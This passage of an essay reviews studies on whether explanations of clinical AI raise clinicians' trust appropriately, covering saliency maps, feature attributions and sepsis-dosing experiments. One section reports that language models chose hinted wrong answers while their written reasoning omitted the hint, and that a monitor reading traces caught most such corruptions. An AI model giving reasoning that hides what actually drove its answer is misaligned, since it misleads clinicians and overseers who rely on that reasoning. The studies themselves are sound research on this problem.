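Rosenbacke (2024), in *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI*, reviewed research published up to March 2023. Of 778 articles screened, only ten measured the effect of explanations on practising clinicians' trust. Five reported that explanations increased trust, three found no significant effect, and two found that trust could go up or down depending on the explanation.

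The count somewhat overstates the strength of the evidence. In one of the five positive studies, a survey of 295 physicians in Taiwan, those who perceived AI results as more explainable were more inclined to trust them. This is a correlation, and trusting the results may have made them seem more explainable. In another, about 70% of pathologists agreed that explanations had increased their trust, but this relies on their own guesses about what caused their attitudes. A third did not clearly report how many clinicians took part. One of the three studies that found no effect involved only two physicians. Rosenbacke judged the risk of bias to be moderate or worse in all ten studies.

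The largest study to find no effect is *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, in which 223 physicians received diagnostic advice, with or without marks on the X-ray showing where the problem was. The marks had no meaningful effect on how confident the physicians were in their final diagnosis. They made emergency and internal medicine physicians more accurate, but not radiologists. Because all the advice was correct, the experiment could not show whether the marks would also have led the physicians to accept wrong advice.

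Both mixed results came from the same British team, whose work helps show why explanations sometimes fail to affect trust. Physicians and pharmacists in cancer care skipped explanations that they found redundant, complex or slow to read. Some misunderstood them, and others consulted them only to confirm what they already thought. In the team's later study of 41 practitioners, participants were more inclined to accept a recommendation that came with an explanation, but were no better at recognising incorrect recommendations.

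Other experiments mostly support premise 3, with complications. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) tested AI treatment recommendations for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Clinicians rated the AI as more useful, and more helpful to their confidence, when it showed which features led to the recommendation. But they also found the cases harder when they had the AI and its explanations. They often followed some parts of a recommendation and not others, which a single measure of willingness would miss.

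In *Painting the black box white* (2022), people reading heart tracings rated their trust in AI before and after using it. Their opinion of the explanations correlated strongly with their trust afterwards (0.71) but only weakly with their trust beforehand (0.27). It is therefore unlikely that people who already trusted AI simply liked everything it produced, although a run of advice they agreed with could have raised both their opinion of the explanations and their final trust. Some researchers also class confidence scores as explanations. In a breast cancer experiment with 28 professionals, Rezaeian and Asan (*Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, 2025) found that high scores substantially increased trust but also led to overreliance and less accurate diagnoses.

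Interviews give a better idea of which explanations clinicians like. Haas and colleagues showed 15 German cardiovascular professionals a prototype that warns of sudden worsening in heart failure. Each saw the same prediction for the same patient, explained in three ways. Most preferred SHAP because they could understand its chart at a glance. They valued counterfactuals for suggesting possible actions, though Haas and colleagues caution against basing treatment directly on them. The third method, anchors, gives a short rule that is enough to fix the prediction, such as "a marker of heart strain above a certain level". The participants found these rules too superficial.

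These are judgements of how satisfying an explanation is, not of whether it helps anyone catch a mistake. A cardiologist may give the least scrutiny to a bar chart she can read in three seconds. Few researchers even ask clinicians for their judgement. In a review of 213 cardiac studies that Haas and colleagues cite, almost half of the studies did not evaluate their explanations at all, and only 11% used feedback from healthcare professionals.

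Wu, Vera and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, interviewed 16 HIV care providers in South Carolina, including physicians, pharmacists and social workers. The providers tried a prototype that displayed a patient's risk of viral failure (when the virus is no longer under control) and the features behind the prediction. They made sense of the predictions through indicators they already used, but considered social circumstances central to their own risk assessments. They also wanted the display to suggest actions they could take. The Danish psychologists also preferred familiar measures, and found the model easier to interpret when it presented its explanation as summary scores like those they knew from clinical questionnaires.

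Wu and colleagues describe trust as conditional and growing over time, as one would hope if trust is to follow reliability. But their prototype was a mock-up of three patients with preset risk levels and no running model. Participants could say what would earn their trust over months, but they could not see whether predictions turned out to be right.

### Explained systems and accurate systems

A recent experiment bears more directly on whether trust follows reliability. In *Social signals dominate clinician trust in medical AI*, Ríos-Díaz (2026) asked 275 Spanish healthcare professionals to rate 16 written scenarios about clinical AI. The scenarios varied in three factors related to outcomes: the system's stated accuracy, the timing of the intervention and the patient's prognosis. They also varied in five factors that Ríos-Díaz calls process signals: interface familiarity, explainability,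 team agreement, supervision and personalisation.

Explainability raised trust strongly, with a coefficient of 0.63, close to those for a familiar interface (0.71) and agreement among colleagues (0.64). The coefficient for stated accuracy was 0.10. Process signals made up 80.3% of the total effect, partly because there were five of them and only three outcome signals. The average effect of a process signal was still about 2.4 times that of an outcome signal.

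This result supports premise 3 but raises a problem for premise 4. The coefficient for explainability estimates its effect with stated accuracy held constant, so the professionals' greater trust in explained systems was not due to higher stated accuracy. Taken at face value, the two coefficients also imply that, other things being equal, an explained system with the lower stated accuracy would be trusted more than an unexplained one with the higher accuracy, by about 0.5. A manufacturer with a limited budget could conclude that it should spend the money on explanations instead of reducing the error rate.

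A defender of premise 4 could reply that explainable products might in practice be more accurate than opaque ones, perhaps because careful manufacturers work on both accuracy and explainability. Clinicians who favour explainable products would then often be right, but only by luck, as if they had trusted a model for its good interface, and only until a careless manufacturer added explanations too. A better reply is that the value of an explanation lies in its content. A doctor reading about Mrs A might notice something wrong with the reasons for this recommendation, and a rating of trust in a described system can't measure that. The vignette study therefore doesn't show whether explanations help clinicians tell good advice from bad. It does count against the assumption that clinicians will keep the reassurance in proportion by attending to a system's accuracy.

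The small effect of accuracy is also hard to interpret, because the size of an effect in any vignette study depends on the contrast the researcher chose. An increase from 92% to 95% accuracy is a small change, whereas adding an explanation where there was none is a qualitative one. A clinician may also discount an accuracy figure on paper because she doubts that it applies to her own patients, yet react strongly when a real system gets three of them wrong. And because nobody is harmed in a vignette, participants can give generous ratings without consequence.

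Evidence from other methods suggests that accuracy matters more than the figure of 0.10 implies. Professionals in Cadena-Yanez and colleagues' study put clinical validation ahead of explainability. In *The Challenges of AI Applications in Health Care*, a qualitative study, health professionals treated accuracy and reliability as the core prerequisites of trust. Patients seem to agree. Wighton (2026), in *Medical AI*, reports on a survey experiment with 3,000 US adults in which the AI's performance was the factor most strongly associated with trust. These results don't necessarily contradict the Spanish ones, because people may sincerely rank accuracy first when asked what matters, yet respond more to a familiar screen or a colleague's approval when rating a particular system. Baseline trust also varied widely among the Spanish professionals, and demographic information accounted for only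 about 6% of the variation.

The questions used to measure stated trust are a further weakness. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) lists items that researchers have used. For one item, clinicians say whether they agree that "I trust the system as it provides interpretations of the results". A doctor who trusts the system because it has been right all year has no good way to answer, and a doctor who agrees endorses premise 3 as well as the system. To test premise 4, researchers need cases with known answers, including some that the system gets wrong. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) reports that in studies using such cases, almost all types of explanation have changed how much weight clinicians give to advice, without necessarily making them better at telling correct advice from incorrect.

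## Whether explanations show how the system reached its answer

According to premise 2, an explanation shows the system's reasons. Whether it does depends on its fidelity, which is how accurately it describes what the model computed. (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) call this faithfulness in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*.) A clinician can judge an explanation's plausibility, which is how sensible it looks to her, by reading it, but someone has to test it against the model to establish its fidelity.

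### A chest X-ray example

Suppose a neural network is trained to detect pneumothorax, air between the lung and the chest wall, on chest X-rays. Doctors often treat pneumothorax by inserting a drain, so many of the positive X-rays in the training data show one, and the network learns to respond to drains. It then flags a patient whose drain is still in place but whose lung has fully re-expanded.

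A faithful saliency map would highlight the drain, and the doctor would have good reason to ignore the flag. But the software could instead put the same highlight on every patient's film, over the top of the lung, where air usually collects when someone sits upright. On most films this would look like competent radiology, even though the highlight would have no connection to the network.

A faithful map can also look wrong to a doctor even when the model's answer is correct. In a severe pneumothorax, the trapped air can push the heart and windpipe towards the other side of the chest. If the network detected that shift, a faithful map would highlight the middle of the chest. A doctor who expected it to highlight the edge of the lung might then dismiss a correct and urgent warning.

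Some networks allow an exact saliency map. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, set out the arithmetic for a common design, which scores each square of a grid laid over the film, averages the scores and adds a constant. With a grid of four squares, the scores might be 8 for the square with the drain, then 2, −1 and −1. Their average is 2, and if the constant is −1, the total is 1, which converts to a 73% probability of pneumothorax. A map of those four scores accounts for the whole output, but the doctor still has to recognise the drain herself, as with any saliency map.

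### How saliency maps perform in tests

Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, tested eight ways of making saliency maps. They scored each map from 0 to 1 on how well it covered the abnormal area that experts had outlined without extending beyond it. Their baseline, much like the fixed picture in the example, was an average of the outlines from earlier films, which they used for every patient.

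For pneumothorax, the average outline scored 0.142. Seven of the eight methods failed to beat it, and four of those did significantly worse. The eighth, XRAI, scored 0.224, while a network trained specifically to outline pneumothorax scored 0.404. For pneumonia, only XRAI (0.519) beat the average outline (0.465).

These scores don't measure fidelity, since a map that misses the pneumothorax may correctly show that the network relied on something else. To test fidelity more directly, Arun and colleagues replaced the network's learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer. A network with random weights has learned nothing about X-rays, so its maps should look quite different from the originals. Five methods failed this test on the pneumothorax films and two failed it on the pneumonia films. XRAI, the method that best matched the experts' outlines, failed on both, producing rather similar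 maps whether or not the network had learned anything.

Chapagai and colleagues trained two networks on chest X-rays from one American hospital and tested them there, at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi. They mainly used Grad-CAM, a popular method for producing saliency maps. On a set of Stanford findings that radiologists had also marked, the map's brightest point fell inside the abnormality 57.5% of the time for one network and 38.1% for the other, compared with 88.8% for the radiologists. Results varied widely by condition. For the better network, the figure was 96% for enlarged hearts at the training hospital and 5% for thickening of the lung's lining in Hanoi.

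They also asked whether a doctor could use the maps to spot wrong findings. Between 47% and 66% of the abnormalities that the networks reported were false alarms. For each map, they measured how strongly the highlighting was concentrated on the chest. At the training hospital, this measure scored 0.48 and 0.52 for the two networks at separating right findings from wrong ones, where 0.5 is chance. The networks' own confidence did somewhat better, at 0.65 and 0.66. In Hanoi, keeping only the more confident half of one network's findings cut the share of false alarms from 57% to 42%, while keeping the half with the most chest-centred maps cut it to 50%. At the training hospital, selecting by map slightly raised the share of false alarms.

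Unfaithfulness to the networks does not adequately explain this failure. The maps changed completely when the researchers scrambled the networks' final layers, so they depended on what the networks had learned, and the exact arithmetic above applies to one of the two networks. The maps failed because a confident false alarm usually comes from something in the chest that resembles disease, which makes its map look as sensible as the map for a correct finding. However, the measure was coarse because it recorded only whether the highlighting fell on the chest, not whether it fell on the right part. No radiologists read the maps in this study, and they might have noticed more.

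### Why two methods can disagree

Different explanation methods can give different accounts of one prediction without either being wrong, because they measure different things. In the simple equation for Mrs A's chances of staying off the ventilator, each point of her breathing index subtracts 0.03 from the log-odds of success. Her index of 60 raises the log-odds by 0.9 compared with a typical ventilated patient's index of 90, but lowers them by 0.9 compared with a healthy adult's index of 30. A display could therefore accurately show her breathing as a point in her favour or a point against her, depending on which comparison it used.

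Methods can also disagree when inputs overlap. Suppose an alarm puts a patient's risk at 80% if she has fast breathing, low blood pressure or both, and at 10% otherwise. For a patient with both, a method that removes one input at a time gives each a score of zero, because the risk stays at 80%. SHAP averages over the orders in which the inputs could be added, and gives each 35 percentage points. A method that adds each input alone to a normal patient gives each 70.

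Some disagreement between methods is approximation error. LIME, another common method, repeatedly hides random pieces of an image and fits a simple formula to the resulting changes in the output. Its result depends partly on which pieces it hides and what it puts in their place. Chapagai and colleagues filled the gaps with black, which produces images unlike any real patient's. They measured how much of the highlighting fell on the chest. For one network, Grad-CAM and SHAP largely agreed and LIME was the outlier, while for the other, Grad-CAM differed from LIME and SHAP. A hospital therefore couldn't resolve such disagreements by picking the method that usually agrees with most of the others.

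Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, showed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units cases where two explanation methods disagreed about the same warning. The software warned up to eight hours ahead that a patient would trigger the hospital's early warning score, and each method listed the three main factors behind the warning. For one patient, the first method's top factor was the vital sign that later set off the alarm, but the second method's list omitted it. For another patient, both lists included the sign that set off the alarm but ranked it differently.

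The clinicians were mostly untroubled. They said they would examine the patient anyway, and they cared more about whether the warning was accurate. "Even if the explanation's not that great", one senior nurse said, it was up to staff to work out what was wrong. That attitude is sensible for an alert whose main effect is to bring someone to the bedside, but it would be less reassuring if the software were recommending a dose.

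Every warning in the study was correct, so the interviews can't show how clinicians would treat conflicting explanations of a false warning. The clinicians also tended to judge explanations by plausibility. A neonatal specialist preferred one method because "it fits with my ground truth". Rahman and colleagues treated an explanation as more correct if it named the vital sign that set off the alarm. But the model might have predicted the deterioration from something else, and the explanation they treated as less correct would then be the faithful one.

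### Validation or interpretable models

In 2021, Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam argued in *The Lancet Digital Health* that current explanation methods cannot justify individual decisions. As *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* summarises their case, the usual methods may not deliver transparency, warranted trust or the detection of bias for a particular patient, and they should not replace rigorous validation. Part of the problem is that the reader has to supply the reason an input mattered, as the doctor did with the drain, and will naturally supply a sensible one. Even if a method is faithful on average, the doctor can't tell whether the explanation in front of her is accurate.

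On this view, the evidence for relying on a system should come from testing it on patients like those it will serve, much as evidence for a drug comes from trials. Explanations can still help engineers find faults. If a developer looks at hundreds of maps and suspects that the network keeps responding to drains, she can check by testing it on films without drains, so the maps are useful even if some are inaccurate.

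Validation is limited because it concerns groups of patients. If a system is right for 95 out of 100 similar patients, doctors have good reason to follow it as a policy, but they still don't know which five it gets wrong. Explanations were supposed to help with those cases. Ghassemi and her colleagues could fairly answer that doctors accept the same limitation with drugs and blood tests, and that a method that only seems to identify the exceptions is worse than none.

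In 2019, Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued that for high-stakes decisions developers should stop explaining opaque models and instead build interpretable ones, such as short scoring systems whose workings a person can follow. She reasoned that an explanation of an opaque model must be wrong somewhere, because an explanation that matched the model perfectly could replace it. If a simple explanatory model agrees with the original for 90% of patients, it misdescribes the original for the other 10%. An interpretable model avoids this problem because it is its own explanation.

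Afroogh and colleagues, who include Ghassemi, make a similar argument, which works well against explanations that imitate the whole model but is less convincing against partial ones. The grid of four scores accurately shows how the network reached 73%, but it couldn't replace the network because it doesn't show how each square got its score. An explanation can therefore be faithful but incomplete, and it may leave out the part that matters to a doctor.

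Critics of Rudin usually object that interpretable models perform worse. Opaque networks became popular largely because they were better at tasks such as reading images, where no one can write down a short list of meaningful inputs. Rudin disputes a general trade-off between interpretability and performance, particularly for tables of measurements, and the difference in performance has to be measured for each task. In York's weaning study, for instance, some models performed better than others.

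*MedicalPatchNet*, a chest X-ray classifier, shows how to measure whether a more interpretable design reduces accuracy on images. It divides the X-ray into patches, scores each one separately and averages the scores. Its developers compared it with a standard network that had the same underlying architecture, training data and training procedure, so any difference in accuracy would come from scoring patches separately. However, a neural network still scores each patch, so only the final step, averaging the scores, is interpretable.

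A small loss of accuracy can be worth accepting for an interpretable model. An interpretable model might make three more mistakes per 100 patients than an opaque one. The final number of mistakes would be the same if seeing the model's workings let doctors correct three more of them without rejecting any more right answers. Rudin argues for interpretable models because the workings they show are the real ones, but that doesn't guarantee that doctors will use them to find mistakes.

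### Written reasoning from language models

Researchers call a language model's step-by-step written reasoning a chain of thought. The model often writes it before giving the answer, so it could show how the model reached that answer. Several recent studies have used medical questions to test whether it does.

In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 100 questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. For each step of reasoning, the model had to quote the part of the question it was using. The researchers then blanked out the quoted passages one at a time and asked again. Only about 10% of the removals changed the answer. This is weaker evidence than it seems that the explanations were unfaithful, because a model may have used two findings, each of which was enough by itself. Removing one would then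 leave the answer unchanged, as with the alarm that responds to either fast breathing or low blood pressure.

In their other main test, whose results are harder to dismiss, they added a line to the question stating that a particular wrong option was correct. The models chose that option in 74% to 85% of cases, and their accuracy fell by 65 to 74 percentage points. Claude's explanations mentioned the hint about half the time, and the other two models' explanations almost never did. When an explanation left out the hint, a doctor reading it would have seen clinical reasons for an answer that the model had usually picked because of the hint.

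Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, edited the clinical facts in exam questions and checked whether the models' reasoning changed to match. In one example, they changed "acute mountain sickness" to "chronic mountain sickness". Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, still reasoned about the acute form and recommended the same drug. Across 11 models whose reasoning the researchers could read, 72.9% of such edits changed neither the reasoning nor the answer. Two clinicians found that the original answer nearly always remained defensible after the edit, so keeping it was usually fine. It is worrying, however, that the written reasoning so often did not reflect the changed facts.

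Xu and colleagues also deleted or altered steps in the reasoning and had the models continue. Accuracy barely changed, even for larger models such as GPT-4o. They call such reasoning decorative, meaning that it doesn't determine the answer. This is a weaker claim than calling it unfaithful, which would mean that it misdescribes what determined the answer. Most of the models were small by current standards, and models can often answer multiple-choice questions from memory. The reasoning text may matter much more on problems that a model can't solve without working through the steps.

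A third study suggests that it sometimes does. In *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026) inserted misleading sentences into 8,627 questions. Some sentences gave fabricated evidence for a wrong answer and others simply asserted it. The bare assertions swayed models more easily. GPT-5.4, for example, adopted the wrong answer 49% of the time after a bare assertion and 21% after fabricated evidence. In a hospital, a mistaken diagnosis that staff copy from one day's notes to the next could have the same effect, even without an attacker.

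Linzmayer and Elhadad distinguish a model's reasoning trace, the working it produces before it responds, from the response that the user reads. In a subset of 1,153 questions, traces mentioned the misleading sentence in 81% to 98% of cases, but responses did so in only 7% to 90%, depending on the model and the type of sentence. GPT-5.4's responses left out the bare assertion 87% of the time. The companies behind the leading closed models withhold the full trace, so a clinician usually sees only the less informative response.

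The researchers then took 40 traces in which a smaller model had adopted the wrong answer without mentioning the misleading sentence. They cut each trace at various points, attached the first part to a version of the question without that sentence, and let the model finish. The later they cut the trace, the more often the model gave the wrong answer. The written reasoning therefore carried the sentence's influence into the answer without acknowledging it, which would mislead a reader.

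Researchers disagree about whether an explanation is unfaithful if it leaves out something that changed the answer. Some hold that it is, while others reply that an explanation can be accurate in what it says without listing every influence. Either way, the omission matters to a doctor deciding whether to follow the advice, because she would discount the recommendation if she knew that it rested on an unsupported line in the notes.

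### Displayed reasoning and deference

*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, a conceptual paper from November 2026, argues that displayed reasoning encourages readers to see the system as something that thinks, because phrases such as "upon reconsidering the evidence" resemble human deliberation. That alone doesn't make readers defer to it, since many people can think but lack the expertise to calculate a drug dose. Deference becomes likely when readers also believe that the system has superior expertise. They may then let its conclusion replace their own judgment, when they should weigh it alongside the other evidence.

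The paper reports no experiment of its own, but it cites a study in paediatric care in which some participants saw explanations that contradicted known medical facts. Some of them concluded that "the model must know something I don't" instead of doubting the system. The paper also warns that fluent reasoning about one task can lead people to assume competence at others, as when a doctor trusts a good pneumonia detector to recognise rare lung diseases. It concludes that developers should actively discourage having models give users reasons for their outputs.

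That recommendation probably goes too far. Linzmayer and Elhadad had a second language model look for answers corrupted by the misleading sentences. When it could read an open model's full trace and had guidance on what to look for, it caught 78% of them and wrongly flagged 5% of sound answers. It caught at most 32% from the responses alone. Reasoning that is unreliable as a guide for a busy doctor can still be useful to a monitor that checks it systematically, and the paper accepts written reasoning for moderation. Mrs A's doctor could also check a written rationale against the chart, however the system produced it.

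## What clinicians do when explained advice is wrong

Checking a rationale against the chart protects Mrs A only if her doctor does it and acts on what she finds. Premise 4, that the added willingness follows the system's reliability, depends on clinicians doing both. Researchers test the premise by deliberately including some wrong advice and comparing clinicians who see an explanation with those who don't.

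### Heatmaps that highlighted bones

In 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an experiment of this kind in the medical journal *JAMA*. They recruited 457 physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treat hospital patients in 13 American states. According to The Hospitalist, a publication for hospital doctors, the clinicians took an online survey in which they read about nine patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays and judged whether each had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD). They assessed two patients with no help, six with a model's predictions and one with advice from an imaginary colleague. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see explanations along with the predictions and 231 to see the predictions alone.

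For three of the six patients, the predictions came from a reasonably accurate model, and for the other three they came from a model the researchers had deliberately biased towards one diagnosis. The trial's registration, which the website Syfrah reproduces, lists three biased versions. One always gave a high likelihood of pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over, another of heart failure for patients with a body mass index of 30 or more, and the third of COPD whenever the researchers had applied a certain filter to the X-ray. The clinicians did not know which kind of model they were seeing.

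The explanations were Grad-CAM heatmaps, shown over the X-ray whenever the model scored a diagnosis above 50 out of 100. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reproduces two of them. On the X-ray of a patient with pneumonia, the accurate model's map covers part of the lung. On the X-ray of a patient without pneumonia, the biased model's map covers the collarbones, chest bones and spine, because low bone density is a sign of old age and the model had learned to predict age. The biased model's map met premise 2's requirement for an explanation, because it showed something the model had really used, in this case plainly the wrong thing. Jabbour and colleagues expected clinicians to notice this and discount the prediction.

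Without AI, the clinicians' assessments were right 73% of the time. AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, a report from a radiology news site, gives their accuracy with each model:

| Predictions from | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 75.9% (up 2.9 points) | 77.4% (up 4.4 points) |
| Biased model | 61.7% (down 11.3 points) | 63.9% (down 9.1 points) |

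With the biased model, clinicians who saw the maps scored about two points higher than those who didn't, but Healthcare Dive reports that the difference was not statistically significant. Even if the difference was real, the maps offset only a fifth of the loss caused by the biased model. Most of that loss was in specificity, which means clinicians more often diagnosed a disease the patient did not have.

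Still, unlike the explanation in the worked example, the heatmaps did not make clinicians more gullible. Clinicians were slightly more accurate with the maps under both models. But although the maps gave them a good reason to doubt the biased model, they had hardly any effect.

These figures can be used to estimate how much protection the heatmaps would offer. Suppose a hospital's model behaves like the standard one for most patients and like the biased one for the rest. Clinicians would do worse with the model than with no AI once the bias affected more than about 20% of patients, or about 33% if the model came with heatmaps. These estimates are rough and depend on small differences, but they suggest that heatmaps could be worth having and would still leave patients over 80 exposed. To protect them, the hospital would have to test the model on that age group.

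Clinicians probably made so little use of the maps partly because two-thirds of them (66.7%) did not know that AI could be systematically biased by patients' demographics. A clinician who doesn't know that a network can infer age from bones has no reason to see a highlighted collarbone as evidence of it, and may just think the map is imprecise. She would often be right, because Grad-CAM's brightest point frequently missed the abnormality in Chapagai and colleagues' tests. The participants were also hospital clinicians, not radiologists, and were answering a web survey in which no patient could be harmed.

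### How the AI Clinician chooses a dose

Researchers could mark the diagnoses in the Michigan study right or wrong, but many treatment decisions have no agreed right answer. In sepsis, for example, patients' blood pressure can fall dangerously, and doctors respond with intravenous fluid and vasopressors, drugs that tighten the blood vessels. Too much or too little of either can kill, and doctors disagree about how much each patient needs.

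The AI Clinician, which Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues introduced in 2018, recommends doses of intravenous fluids and vasopressors for patients with sepsis. It uses reinforcement learning, in which software learns which actions lead to the best long-term results. Such software often learns by trial and error, which would be unacceptable with septic patients, so the AI Clinician learned from old records. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) describes how the developers took the records of 17,083 adults with sepsis from intensive care units in Boston and divided each patient's stay into four-hour blocks. A clustering algorithm then used more than 40 measurements to sort the patients in each block into 750 "states", each a group of patients in a similar condition.

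For each state, reinforcement learning estimates how good every available combination of doses is. The estimate is called a Q-value, and in its simplest form it is:

Q(state, doses) = expected reward in this block + expected Q-value of the best doses in the next state

The reward is a score for a good outcome, such as survival. A dose therefore gets credit for both its immediate result and the condition it tends to leave the patient in. The software assigns a new patient to the nearest state and recommends the doses with the highest Q-value for that state.

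Suppose, as an invented example, that 80% of patients in one clinical state survived after moderate noradrenaline (the most common vasopressor) and little fluid, and 70% survived after a lot of fluid. The software would favour less fluid. But the doctors in Boston may have given more fluid to patients who looked worse in ways that no measurement recorded. The fluid would then appear harmful because sicker patients received it, and an accurate explanation of the recommendation would contain the same mistake.

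### Doses with and without an explanation

Nagendran and colleagues asked 86 intensive care doctors to each set hourly doses of fluid and vasopressor on a computer for 16 patients, the first four of them for practice. For some patients the doctors saw only the clinical data. For others they also saw the range of doses other doctors had given to similar patients, the AI Clinician's doses, or the AI Clinician's doses with an explanation. Different doctors saw the same patient under different conditions, so the researchers could measure how much each kind of information changed the dose.

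Plain advice from the AI moved the fluid dose by an average of 90 ml an hour, and explained advice moved it by 85. Both moved the vasopressor dose by 0.05 micrograms per kilogram per minute. Other doctors' doses moved prescriptions by 70 ml and 0.04 micrograms, but neither change was statistically significant. The AI's advice evidently influenced the doctors, but the explanation had no detectable further effect. They spent about as long on each patient with the explanation (83 seconds) as without it (79 seconds), which doesn't suggest that they studied it closely.

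The explanation may not have been worth studying closely. It listed the five measurements on which the patient was nearest to the average for the assigned state. From this list, a doctor could see why the software chose that state, but not why the recommended doses had the highest Q-value there, which she would want to know if she disagreed with them. Several participants said the measurements didn't seem physiologically plausible as reasons. A better explanation might have had more effect. Nagendran and colleagues also suggest that advice without an explanation may already have shifted most doctors' decisions as far as they were willing to go.

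This study is evidence against premise 3, at least for simple explanations like these. It provides less evidence about premise 4 because nobody knew which doses were right, so a shift of 85 ml could have been an improvement for one patient and a mistake for another.

On average, doctors in training rated the usefulness of the explanations at 2.22 out of 5, and senior doctors rated it at 1.97. These ratings did not correlate with how closely a doctor followed the explained advice. Doctors' general attitudes to AI had no significant association with their behaviour either. Much of the evidence for premise 3 comes from asking clinicians what they think of explanations, so these results weaken it.

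### Unsafe doses on a simulated ward

Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, used a more realistic setting and included clearly wrong advice. They built a ward in a simulation suite, with a mannequin for the patient, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Thirty-eight intensive care physicians each saw six patients with sepsis. For each patient, the physicians did an examination and chose doses, then saw an AI recommendation and chose again. Finally, they said whether they would stop the machine if it were about to give its own doses automatically.

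Four of the six recommendations were safe and two were unsafe. The researchers wrote all six rather than taking them from the real AI Clinician, but the physicians believed they were assessing a system that had done well on past data. Each recommendation appeared with four explanations: how much better the doses were than the alternatives according to the Q-values, the predicted change in the patient's risk of death, the five most important measurements, and the three past cases that had most influenced the system.

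The physicians stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. Festor and colleagues' headline figure for unsafe advice is 92%, which includes physicians who asked for a senior opinion without stopping the machine. The 29% excludes such requests, even though physicians asked for a second opinion after 36% of safe recommendations, so 83% is the fairer figure to compare it with.

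This result is encouraging. The physicians allowed 71% of the safe advice and 17% of the unsafe advice, a gap of 54 percentage points, compared with 40 at the imaginary hospitals without explanations. For one unsafe recommendation per physician, the nurse also followed a script and tried up to three times to change the physician's mind. Only two of the 38 physicians, both junior, switched from stopping the unsafe advice to allowing it. Junior physicians asked for a second opinion in 70% of cases, compared with 28% for senior physicians. On a ward where a senior colleague was available, these requests would catch some of the junior physicians' mistakes.

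However, the errors were deliberately extreme. In one case, the system recommended a sharp increase in vasopressors for a patient with infected, leaking heart valves and already high blood pressure. When the team tested the cases on other doctors, 93% of the doctors' ratings matched the team's safe and unsafe labels. A physician who had just chosen her own dose could tell that the system's was badly wrong by comparing the two.

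Real software may well make errors that are much harder to see. Among the physicians whose eye movements the team could record, the first choice of fluid dose differed from the group's average by a mean of 217 ml an hour. A recommendation 150 ml an hour too high for a patient would fall well within that disagreement, so most physicians would have no obvious reason to stop it. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of unsafe could make physicians look better at stopping bad advice than they are.

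Unsafe advice was also unusually common in the simulation, and a physician who sees it twice in an hour is likely to stay alert. If only one recommendation in 100 were unsafe and physicians behaved the same way, they would stop about 30 of the 100, nearly all of them safe. Few hospitals would tolerate this for long. Physicians would probably learn to intervene less, and might then let more unsafe advice through.

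The dose changes were less reassuring than the decisions to stop. After unsafe advice, physicians changed their own vasopressor dose by an average of 0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute, compared with 0.01 after safe advice. For fluid, the changes were 40 ml an hour after unsafe advice and 80 ml after safe advice. Weight on advice, which measures how far a person moves from her first answer towards the recommendation, did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe advice. A physician can therefore refuse to let the machine treat the patient and still be influenced by the dose it recommends. The physicians most influenced by unsafe advice tended to ask for a second opinion, so a colleague might have corrected some of these doses.

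### Where the physicians looked

The study had no group without explanations, so the physicians' decisions alone can't show whether the explanations helped them reject the unsafe doses. The team also fitted the physicians with eye-tracking glasses, which worked for 19 of the 38. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (2024), Nagendran, Festor and colleagues counted fixations, the moments when the eyes rest on one place. The AI screen received an average of 962 fixations when the advice was unsafe and 704 when it was safe. The explanations received an average of 94 when the advice was unsafe and 75 when it was safe.

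The researchers concluded that physicians did not clearly pay more attention to explanations when the advice was unsafe, but they also calculated that 19 people were too few to detect a difference. Average attention to the explanations rose by a quarter for unsafe advice, compared with 37% for the whole screen. With so small a sample, this could mean either that physicians ignored the explanations or that they consulted them somewhat more when the advice looked wrong.

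Another limitation is that each patient's explanations were the same whether the advice was safe or unsafe. The team didn't vary them because that would have required many more groups. Physicians who read the explanations could therefore find the error only by noticing that the reasons didn't fit the dose. The study can give some idea of whether physicians turn to explanations when advice looks wrong, but it can't show whether a faithful explanation of a bad recommendation would have helped them.

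The physicians did not look back at the chart or the monitor significantly more after unsafe advice either. They probably recognised the dose as absurd and saw no need to investigate. Afterwards they rated the usefulness of the explanations at an average of 3.2 on a scale from 0 to 4, much more favourably than the 86 doctors had. But the ratings were again unrelated to behaviour, in this case how often the physicians had looked at each type of explanation.

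### Learning from patients' outcomes

Doctors who follow bad advice on a real ward will often find out how the patient fared, so experience might expose a bad system even if explanations don't. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested this in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, using two experiments with 223 physicians recruited online.

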